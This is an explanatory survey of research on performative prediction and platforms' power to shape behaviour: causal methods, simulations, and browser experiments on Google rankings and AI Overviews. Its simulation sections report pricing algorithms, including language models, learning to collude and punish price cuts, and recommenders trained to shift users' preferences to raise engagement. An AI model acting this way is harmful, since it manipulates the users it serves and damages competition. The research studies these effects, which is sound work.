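Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most twice the sum of two errors. The misspecification error comes from using the wrong family, and more data does not remove it. The statistical error comes from having a limited sample. In a broad class of problems, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data. They compare this with a method that assumes no particular family, whose error bound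 shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. With nine parameters, cutting that bound to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data.

This makes a strong case for assuming some form, even an imperfect one. The case is weaker when a firm knows little about how people respond, and Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may then be of limited use. Their experiments use simulated populations whose true response they chose, so they know the misspecification error, which a real firm does not.

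### Using natural variation over time

Outside investigators usually cannot randomise a platform's predictions or choose which models it deploys. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) ask when observational data alone would be enough for such investigators. They define the steerability of consumption as the change in average consumption if a platform switched from one action to another, such as recommending ten videos on a subject instead of six. An investigator could use this kind of effect to assess performative power.

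Their model tracks consumption x and the platform's action u from one period to the next:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

In the first line, this week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and an outside shock ξ, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to cryptocurrency videos. In the second, the platform bases its recommendations on this week's viewing and its earlier recommendations. The investigator wants to estimate g, the effect of recommendations on viewing.

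Suppose two people each watched five hours of cryptocurrency videos this week, but last week one watched five hours and the other watched one. Because the platform's recommendations still partly reflect last week, the first person now gets ten cryptocurrency recommendations and the second gets six. If the first person watches more than the second next week, the statistical model attributes the difference to the recommendations. The comparison works even though the platform follows a fixed rule and never randomises.

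Estimating the effect requires shocks in two successive weeks. The earlier shock makes people's recommendations differ, and the later one allows people with different histories to end up with the same viewing this week. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are enough if the platform responds to changes in viewing, and that with fewer than two the effect can be impossible to identify. They advise auditors to study the period just after unexpected news or an economic shock. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the auditor observes people for longer.

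The comparison assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the first person has formed a habit that this week's hours do not capture, the investigator will mistake the habit for an effect of the platform. Cheng and colleagues argue that investigators can add measures of long-term habits to x. But each added measure makes it harder to find people who are alike in every respect but received different recommendations.

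They demonstrate this difficulty with US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating the price as the platform's action and the quantity sold as consumption. They classified prices and quantities as high or low and compared periods with the same history of demand. The table shows how many histories never occurred with a high price.

| Past periods in the history | Histories with no high-price case | Share of the data in those histories |
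|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 of 31 | 4.6% |
| 9 | 73 of 145 | 25.9% |

With one past period, the estimate implied that sales were roughly 15% lower at high prices. With five or more, the estimate for high prices was undefined. The checks for bias also favoured short histories, but they measure the bias caused by missing combinations. They cannot rule out a separate influence from older demand or from something missing from the data, such as a poor harvest. The exercise involved no recommendation algorithm, so it tests the statistical method without showing that the method works on a digital platform.

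### Margins of error when a model retrains

Retraining makes the margin of error harder to calculate, because each round's data depend on the previous round's model, which was itself an uncertain estimate. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) work out how these errors accumulate in large samples.

In the earlier price example, the firm uses the average price in its sample as its next forecast. Suppose the sampling error in each round has a standard deviation of $0.40. An error of $1 in one forecast moves the next average by ε dollars, the one after by ε² dollars, and so on. After many rounds the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.40/√(1 − ε²), which is $0.46 when ε = 0.5 and $0.92 when ε = 0.9. An analyst who ignored the feedback would report $0.40 in both cases.

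The right margin depends on how strongly people respond, which the firm doesn't know. To estimate this, Li and colleagues propose that the firm also deploy slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter. For example, it could charge slightly different prices in different local markets. This is practical for a policy with two or three parameters but not for a neural network with millions. Their theory also requires the ratio ρ to be below 1. They tested the method only on simulated data, with two parameters and very weak feedback (a sensitivity of about 0.02). In large samples, the intervals contained the true values about 90% of the time.

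These intervals describe the parameters of a retrained or stable model. They are not intervals for the sensitivity or for performative power.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to several competing firms and to Lin and Zrnic's approach. In that approach, the interval surrounds the answer that the assumed family would give with unlimited data. In the coin example, with more flips, the interval would narrow around a forecast of 0.81 and eventually exclude the true best forecast of 1.

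### Designs that exploit cut-offs

Many systems turn a continuous score into a discrete decision, and people just above and just below the cut-off are often nearly alike. If their outcomes differ sharply, the decision is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that people cannot place themselves precisely on one side of the cut-off and that nothing else relevant changes there. The estimate applies to people near the cut-off and may not hold for others.

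Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam used this design in a 2015 study of search advertising. A search engine gives each advertisement a score and shows the one with the highest score at the top. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference decides which advertisement gets the better slot. According to Hardt and colleagues, the study fitted a separate straight line relating click rates to scores on each side of the threshold, allowing for differences between keywords. The jump between the lines at the threshold is the effect of position. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 48 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared.

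### From position effects to performative power

Hardt and colleagues then show how to turn such a number into a lower bound on performative power, using a method they call the discrete display design. The design starts with a platform that scores all available items for each viewer and shows the top two, in order.

The outcome z(u) lists the probabilities that viewer u clicks on each item or on nothing. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The action set contains every scoring rule whose scores differ from the current rule's by at most δ, where δ is the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores under the current rule. One rule in this set swaps the top two items for every viewer.

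The bound follows in a few steps:

- Performative power P is at least the average change caused by the swap, which is one of the rules in the set.
- For each viewer, the total change in the list is at least the change in the probability of clicking on the item that was on top.
- The average size of these changes is at least the size of their average.
- That average is the causal effect of position, so P is at least as large as the effect of position.

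Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that the search engine's power over clicks was at least 0.0048, which is 21% of the second slot's average click rate of 0.0233. Their argument supports a bound twice as large. The probabilities in each list must add up to 1, so if the top item loses 0.0048, the other entries together must gain 0.0048, and the total change is at least 0.0096.

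The advertising study measured one swap at a time, while the bound concerns a swap for all viewers together, so using the study's result in the bound assumes no interference. Viewers of search advertisements rarely influence each other, but advertisers might rewrite their advertisements or change their bids if the engine reversed every ranking. The study also measured near-ties, while the bound also relies on applying its result to searches in which one advertisement scored far above the other. A later experiment avoided relying on near-ties by using a browser extension to rearrange search results.

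The method's main advantage is that an investigator can reuse published position effects without access to the platform. But this bound covers only clicks on advertisements, and those clicks may matter little to the people clicking.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave educators a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The state's education department said the predictions could lead to interventions that prevent pupils from dropping out.

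Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*) used nearly a decade of data to evaluate a system that predicts pupils' risk of dropping out. Because the system sorted pupils into risk categories, they could compare the graduation rates of pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a boundary. They found that it ranked pupils' risk accurately. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not reliably rule out that it had no positive effect.

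This result does not show that the effect was zero. Suppose a warning raises a pupil's chance of graduating from 80% to 83%. By the formula above, a randomised test would need about 1,300 pupils per group for a 50% chance of detecting the difference and about 2,600 for an 80% chance. A comparison at a cut-off needs more pupils, because it can use only those near the boundary and must also estimate how graduation rates vary with the score. A study could easily miss a three-point improvement, even though it would mean many more graduates across a state.

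Even a precise estimate of zero at the boundary would leave several explanations open. The state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Teachers may have ignored the warnings or given extra help that did not work. Or they may have looked at the scores rather than the warnings and helped pupils on both sides of the boundary equally, in which case the system could have had a large effect without producing any jump.

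Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that, even if the individual predictions are accurate and the help works, the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district. To find out why the warnings had no clear effect, an investigator would need a record of which pupils received help, what kind, and whether it began before or after the warning.

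## Simulations of credit scoring, recommendation and pricing

In Wisconsin, nobody recorded how schools responded to the warnings. In a simulation, researchers write the response rule themselves, so they know the whole distribution map. They can deploy any number of models on the same population and compare the same simulated person under two systems, which is impossible with real people. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a firm able to simulate its environment in enough detail could train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. But the response rule is an assumption, so a simulation shows only what would happen if people followed it.

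### Retraining a credit model

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a model of default risk while applicants adapt to it, a case of strategic classification. The simulation used records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, and how many open credit lines and real estate loans they had. Changing these features did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

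The sensitivity ε was set by hand, to values that include 0.01 and 80. If the model gives the number of open credit lines a coefficient of 0.1, every applicant lowers that number by 0.001 standard deviations at ε = 0.01, which is negligible, and by 8 standard deviations at ε = 80, which is absurd for real borrowers.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The theory guarantees convergence only if ε is below γ/β, which here is at most about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value that met this condition. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it, also converged for the small values. It did so even though none of the tested values met its stricter condition, so the guarantees are conservative.

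In a version with two features, the researchers plotted the performative risk across a range of models and marked the lowest point. When ε was small, retraining ended close to that point.

### Recommenders trained on behaviour they shaped

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items appear in each round, and each user chooses one item they have not chosen before. Users know on average 98% of an item's utility to them before they choose. They multiply this known utility by the item's rank raised to the power −0.8, and choose the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore beats one in first place only if the user expects over six times as much utility from it. The researchers chose this exponent to approximate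 real click rates, and report that other values gave the same results.

The simulation compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one, which ranks items by their true utility. Only a simulation can include the ideal recommender, because nobody knows real users' true utilities. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained every round after the first ten, using data that their own recommendations had influenced.

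To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or one third. The final measure is the difference between this index and the same users' index under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes would choose many of the same items anyway.

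When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. With repeated training, all four common recommenders made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess grew without a corresponding gain in utility. The users who lost the most utility generally had the largest increases in similarity. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items, which measuring user similarity alone would not have shown.

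### Pricing programs that learn from each other

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices are set by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one entry:

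new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α controls how quickly new results replace old ones. If α = 0.15, the old value is 10, the profit is 1 and the best next value is 12, the new value is 10.36. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table.

The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. Average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

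High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn. But these programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one firm undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. When the programs were set to give future profits little weight, the profit gain fell to as low as 16%. The coarse grid of prices alone could account for a gain of about 12%.

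With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if firms change prices hourly and about 19 months if they change them every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that the timescale is still irrelevant to real firms. It adds that the simulated rivals must commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, and start at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule it considers outperforms that algorithm.

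Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, review later simulations that weaken the objection about time. Q-learning programs and large language models reached high prices much faster when they started with pre-trained strategies. But many other learning algorithms do not collude, at least under the paper's definition of collusion. Field data are needed to determine whether pricing software has raised real fuel or rent prices.

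### Whether training exploits a system's influence

A firm's performative power is the most it could change people, but its training method may never lead it to use that power. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to use such power. The paper's term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in the data that an algorithm itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive were absent.

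In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, almost never produced programs that did this. Another version of the test kept the same measure of error but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that predicted more than 0.5 had lower errors later, so they tended to survive and be copied.

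A similar pattern appeared in a toy news recommender. The simulation was built so that showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Since the simulated users followed the same rules under both methods, the difference came from the training. Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused, largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

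In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a platform could predict changes in users' preferences before deploying a recommender. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

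| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A platform that measured only engagement (the first column) would choose the long-term recommender. That recommender's users ended up with items that had no value to them by their initial preferences. The version in the last row was also rewarded in training for its scores in the other two columns. It produced somewhat less engagement but changed preferences much less.

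Real platforms cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices, then used it to train and evaluate new recommenders. The network predicted that the three scores of the unpenalised long-term recommender would total 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. Its prediction for the penalised version was closer, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. It therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real platform.

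### Language models as simulated users

Newer simulations replace the formula for users' choices with a language model. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to write a profile of each shopper's interests and motives from the purchase histories of real Amazon customers, 4,905 for office products and 19,412 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated shopper chose one of five recommended items, and the recommender then retrained on the choices.

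The researchers compared two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which produce an item's code piece by piece. They again used the Jaccard index, this time to measure the overlap between different shoppers' recommendation lists. Two five-item lists score 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two.

| Recommender | Office products, final cycle | Toys, final cycle |
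|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users' lists less alike. The office results support this, but for toys OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four.

The paper justifies using language models as shoppers by citing earlier studies that found such agents to be effective user simulators. Starting from real histories also makes the agents' initial interests more realistic. Neither point shows that an agent would react to a new list as the real customer would. The agents also had to choose one of the five items every time, whereas a real shopper can search for something else or buy nothing.

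A more direct check tests whether simulated users reproduce a known human reaction. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 language-model agents only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the agents tended to rate those genres higher, consistent with evidence that repeated exposure increases liking. This result supports the claim that simulated users react in the same direction as people, but not that they react as strongly, and the paper calls for validation on other datasets. A stronger test would give simulated and real users the same randomly chosen change in recommendations and compare how much each group's behaviour changed.

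### What survives a different response rule

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of purchases and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm data, and varied the probability that a user follows a recommendation instead of choosing independently. On Amazon, raising this probability from 0 to 1 more than doubled the similarity between users for three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced similarity. Whether recommenders homogenise users, as Chaney and colleagues found, therefore depends on the algorithm and the market.

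Even the direction of an effect can depend on the comparison. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by the same group, concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's consumption more diverse. The group's 2026 paper calls this gain illusory, because individual diversity fell over time however often users followed recommendations. But the fall must have another cause, because it also occurred when nobody followed recommendations. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from items they already consume often. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different rates of following recommendations at the same date, as the 2025 paper did.

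In credit, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) used the same task with a different response rule, which replaces applicants' changeable features with those of another person chosen at random. The new values are unrelated to the applicant's own risk, so according to the paper, retraining should make the model rely less on those features. Under the original rule, everyone shifts by the same amount, so the features still distinguish applicants as well as before. A bank would therefore draw different conclusions about which features to trust depending on which rule it used.

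Two conclusions depend less on the choice of response rule. Retraining converges when the response is weak enough, and the theorem that shows this covers any response rule that meets its conditions. Training methods that rewarded later results also shifted users further in the recommender simulations of both Krueger and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues, which used different response rules. But both teams built environments in which shifting users improved the system's results.

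The researchers chose how strongly the simulated people respond, or left it to a language model, so none of these numbers estimates the effect of a real deployment. A platform cannot measure how strongly its customers respond by counting how often they buy what it recommends, because some would have bought the same items anyway.

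## Randomised experiments on search pages

The top result on a search page gets the most clicks, but this could be only because search engines try to put the most relevant result first. Separating the effect of position from that of relevance requires showing people the same results in a different order. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this in *An engine not a camera*, without access to any search engine's algorithm, and produced the first field estimate of performative power.

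### How Powermeter works

The researchers built an extension for the Chrome browser, called Powermeter, and 85 people kept it running during their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension went through three steps:

1. It hid the page before any results became visible.
2. It located the results, ads and boxes on the page and chose an arrangement at random.
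3. It moved or hid items to match that arrangement, then revealed the page.

This took about 40 milliseconds, which is too short for people to notice. The extension never added or rewrote anything. If a participant reloaded the page or repeated the search, they got the same arrangement.

| Arrangement | Change to the page |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Swap 1–2 | The first and second results trade places |
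| Swap 1–3 | The first and third results trade places |
| Swap 2–3 | The second and third results trade places |
| Hide ads and boxes | Ads at the top and shopping boxes disappear |
| Hide and swap | Ads and boxes disappear, and the first and second results trade places |
| Hide boxes | Only shopping boxes disappear |

"Results" here means ordinary search results, excluding ads. A shopping box is a panel of products above or beside them. The researchers had little data from Bing, so they used only the control and the first swap there.

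Each participant had a random number in place of a name. With each click, the extension sent the position and type of the clicked item, the arrangement, and a few facts about the page, such as whether it contained ads. The researchers never stored search terms or the addresses of the sites people visited. This protects participants but prevents anyone from checking whether position matters more for, say, medical searches than for shopping.

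Powermeter randomises searches rather than people, so each participant saw many arrangements. The comparison is valid only if the arrangement of results in one search does not affect behaviour in another, which is the no-interference assumption. A participant who repeatedly found poor results at the top might stop trusting the top result, and their clicks in control searches would change too. The researchers therefore kept the changes small, and people who tried an early version gave no sign of noticing them. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, ended after one week because the altered results were noticeably worse.

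### What happens when a result moves down

The participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have changed their behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the items. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

When Google's first result moved down one place, its click rate fell from 43% to 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this change the performativity gap:

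gap = click rate under the new arrangement − click rate under the control

Here the gap is 0.24 − 0.43 = −0.19. Dividing the size of the gap by the original click rate gives an algorithmic distortion of 0.19/0.43 = 0.44, so the result lost 44% of its clicks. Moving the first result down two places produced a gap of −0.27 and reduced its clicks by more than half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third place.

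Like other changes in a group average, the gap gives a lower bound on performative power. The bound uses the gap's absolute value, because the gap for a demotion is negative. Here the outcome is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google ranks first and 0 otherwise. If the action set consists of the three swaps, Google's power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27.

Hardt and colleagues had used the discrete display design to derive a bound of only 0.0048 for search advertisements. This figure is not directly comparable with Powermeter's, because it is based on clicks per appearance of an advertisement, while Powermeter's data consist entirely of clicks. Powermeter's gap therefore excludes any effect of a worse arrangement making people give up without clicking.

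Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. An engineer who retrained the ranking on these clicks would therefore tend to keep the existing order, even if another order were better. In performative prediction terms, all the rankings were close to stable. Google's order was still better than the alternatives, because its first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

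### Adding ads and shopping boxes

Shopping boxes took 22.4% of the clicks on pages where they appeared, mostly from ordinary results. Ads took nearly 30% where they appeared. To measure the combined effect of extra content and demotion, the researchers examined searches that produced a shopping box, which were 3.2% of all events. The baseline was a page with the extra content hidden and the results in Google's order.

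| Change from the baseline | Share of clicks the first result loses |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads, and move the result down one place | 66% |

The 66% loss is a fall of 25 percentage points, from about 38% of clicks to 13%. It is close to the 69% loss expected if the two changes acted independently. Adding the box and ads leaves the result with 56% of its clicks, and if moving it down one place leaves it with 56% of those, it keeps 31%.

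These figures are less certain than those for simple swaps. The 3.2% of events is roughly 1,500 clicks across seven arrangements, or about 200 each if the arrangements were equally common.

### The Google Shopping case

The researchers chose these arrangements because of an antitrust case about price-comparison sites. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google began in 2008 to place its own comparison service at or near the top of its search results, while its ranking algorithms demoted rival services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

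The case depended partly on the same question that Powermeter addresses. The Commission reported that the top result received about 35% of clicks on ordinary results, and that moving it to third place reduced its clicks by about 50%, so relevance could not fully explain its popularity. It also found that certain rivals had suddenly lost 80% of their traffic in France, 85% in the United Kingdom and as much as 92% in Germany. Over the period of the abuse, traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom.

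Google appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission's analysis contained methodological errors. It lost in the General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice in 2024. However, the Court's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) explains that a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by favouring its own services, and that the judgment rested on the characteristics of this market and the circumstances of the case. A large effect on clicks is therefore not enough to establish abuse, though it can support such a finding.

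A rival shopping site cares about its total traffic, and only some of that comes from Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a worked example of how to get from clicks to traffic:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

| Input | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the site's incoming traffic that comes from Google | Assumption, close to the highest share in the Commission's decision (82%) |
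| 0.7 | Share of those visits that occur while the site is in the top two results | Assumption |
| 0.8 | Adjustment for a 20% smaller effect in second place | Assumption |
| 0.66 | Share of clicks lost in first place | Powermeter experiment |

On these inputs, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 40% of the visits from Google occurred while the site was in the top two, the result would be 17%. The figure of 0.66 also includes the effect of ads, whereas the case concerned demotion and Google's own shopping boxes. Using 0.53, the figure for the box without ads, gives 24%. A larger demotion would raise the estimate, since the example assumes a drop of one place and the Commission described a fall to page four.

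The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced a further €460 million fine for self-preferencing on Google Search. The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest platforms, does not require the Commission to investigate effects or harm to judge how serious a breach is, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which examined the full decision. An experiment like Powermeter would therefore matter less in such a case than it would have in 2017.

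### Limits of the Powermeter study

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email from people they trusted, and told them the purpose of the study. This group may not search as the general public does, and its 85 members averaged more than 500 clicks each, so a few unusual people could affect the results. The Commission's decision reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, which is reassuring. The evidence from Bing is much weaker. Position appeared to have a larger effect there than on Google, but a sample of about 600 searches is too small to conclude that Bing has more power over its users.

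The experiment measured immediate clicks. If a search engine demoted a site permanently, the site's loss of traffic could be smaller than the experiment measured, because regular customers might learn to visit it directly, or larger, because other people might never discover it. Websites also had no reason to respond to an experiment that reached 85 people, but a real change in ranking might lead them to buy ads or redesign their pages. In the Google Shopping case, some rivals adapted and recovered only part of their traffic.

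Search pages have also changed since data collection ended in January 2024. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews a standard feature for users in the United States. These AI-written answers usually appear above the ordinary results and link to some of their sources.

### A randomised test of AI answers

Publishers say AI Overviews take away their visitors, while Google says the links in the overviews send people to useful pages. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested this with a custom Chrome extension. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and followed them for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left search pages unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the remaining results up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to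 AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

Unlike Powermeter, this experiment assigned each person to one version for the whole period, so their experience of one version could not affect their searches with another. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42% of searches.

| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, searches that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
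| Searches with no such click, searches that trigger an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

These counts exclude clicks on ads. When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% and made a search with no such click 33% more likely. The third row is a check on the design, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference between the groups there was not statistically significant.

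Across all searches, the reduction was 0.12 clicks per search, or about 19%. If the population is all the searches in the study and the only action is to switch overviews off, Google's performative power is at least 0.12 clicks per search. Counting only searches that trigger an overview gives a larger number because the population is different.

In a later summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. They also found no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left immediately. This result counts against Google's claim that overviews send websites fewer but better visits. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

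The whole effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. In those searches, hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference. This fits Powermeter's finding that prominence matters, but the experiment did not randomise where overviews appeared. Google may place them lower for searches in which people would click through to a website anyway.

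The overviews did not change how often people searched. The researchers also detected no effect on ad clicks, though this estimate was less precise. People in the two groups were equally satisfied with Google, and over 95% either noticed no change to the page or were unsure. In a much smaller controlled study, *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 15 of 30 participants preferred a search engine with AI summaries and eight preferred one without. Participants clicked on an average of 3.83 results with summaries and 4.67 without, but individuals varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

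People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people in the group removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI than those who left, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### What observational studies add

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview, compared with 16% of other pages.

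Google shows overviews more often for long searches and for questions. People who ask a question may want a quick fact and be less likely to click even without an overview. The researchers still found the differences after adjusting for the form of the search and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, after the browsing, so some participants may have seen a different version of the page.

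The later experiment gives some idea of how much such differences between searches matter. Among people who saw the normal Google page, searches with an overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). The overviews themselves reduced clicks by 38%. Simply comparing searches with and without an overview would have been nearly right in that sample, because searches that trigger an overview attract almost as many clicks as others when it is hidden, which nobody could have known without hiding the overviews.

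Google introduced overviews in the United States before most of Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this difference in timing to compare search-engine visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions of the same articles.

| Edition | Average monthly visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | Average monthly visits per article, May to December 2024 | Ratio |
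|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Visits to both editions fell, so overviews do not account for all of the 16% decline in English visits. Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives 0.945, so English traffic fell about 5.5% relative to German traffic. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that traffic in the two languages would have changed in the same proportion without overviews. The two series moved together in the five months before the launch, but the assumption would fail if, for example, English speakers switched to chatbots faster than German speakers.

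The estimated 5.5% decline is much smaller than the 38% in the experiment, partly because it measures a different quantity. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some searches. If the entire decline came from American readers, their visits fell by about 14%. Wikipedia is also one of the sources that overviews cite most often, which may bring some visitors back. The direction of the effect can also differ between websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan contrast their result with Reddit, where commenting increased and which overviews also cite frequently.

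Declines in traffic alone are weaker evidence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, so they cannot explain any loss in the first two of those three years.

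Two-week experiments may also miss slower changes in habits. PPC Land describes a study of people who gained access to search within ChatGPT when OpenAI expanded it. Their use of traditional search engines fell by 9.4% overall, and the decline had reached 17% by the twentieth week. The study concerns a competitor to AI Overviews, but it shows that people's response to AI search can keep growing for months.

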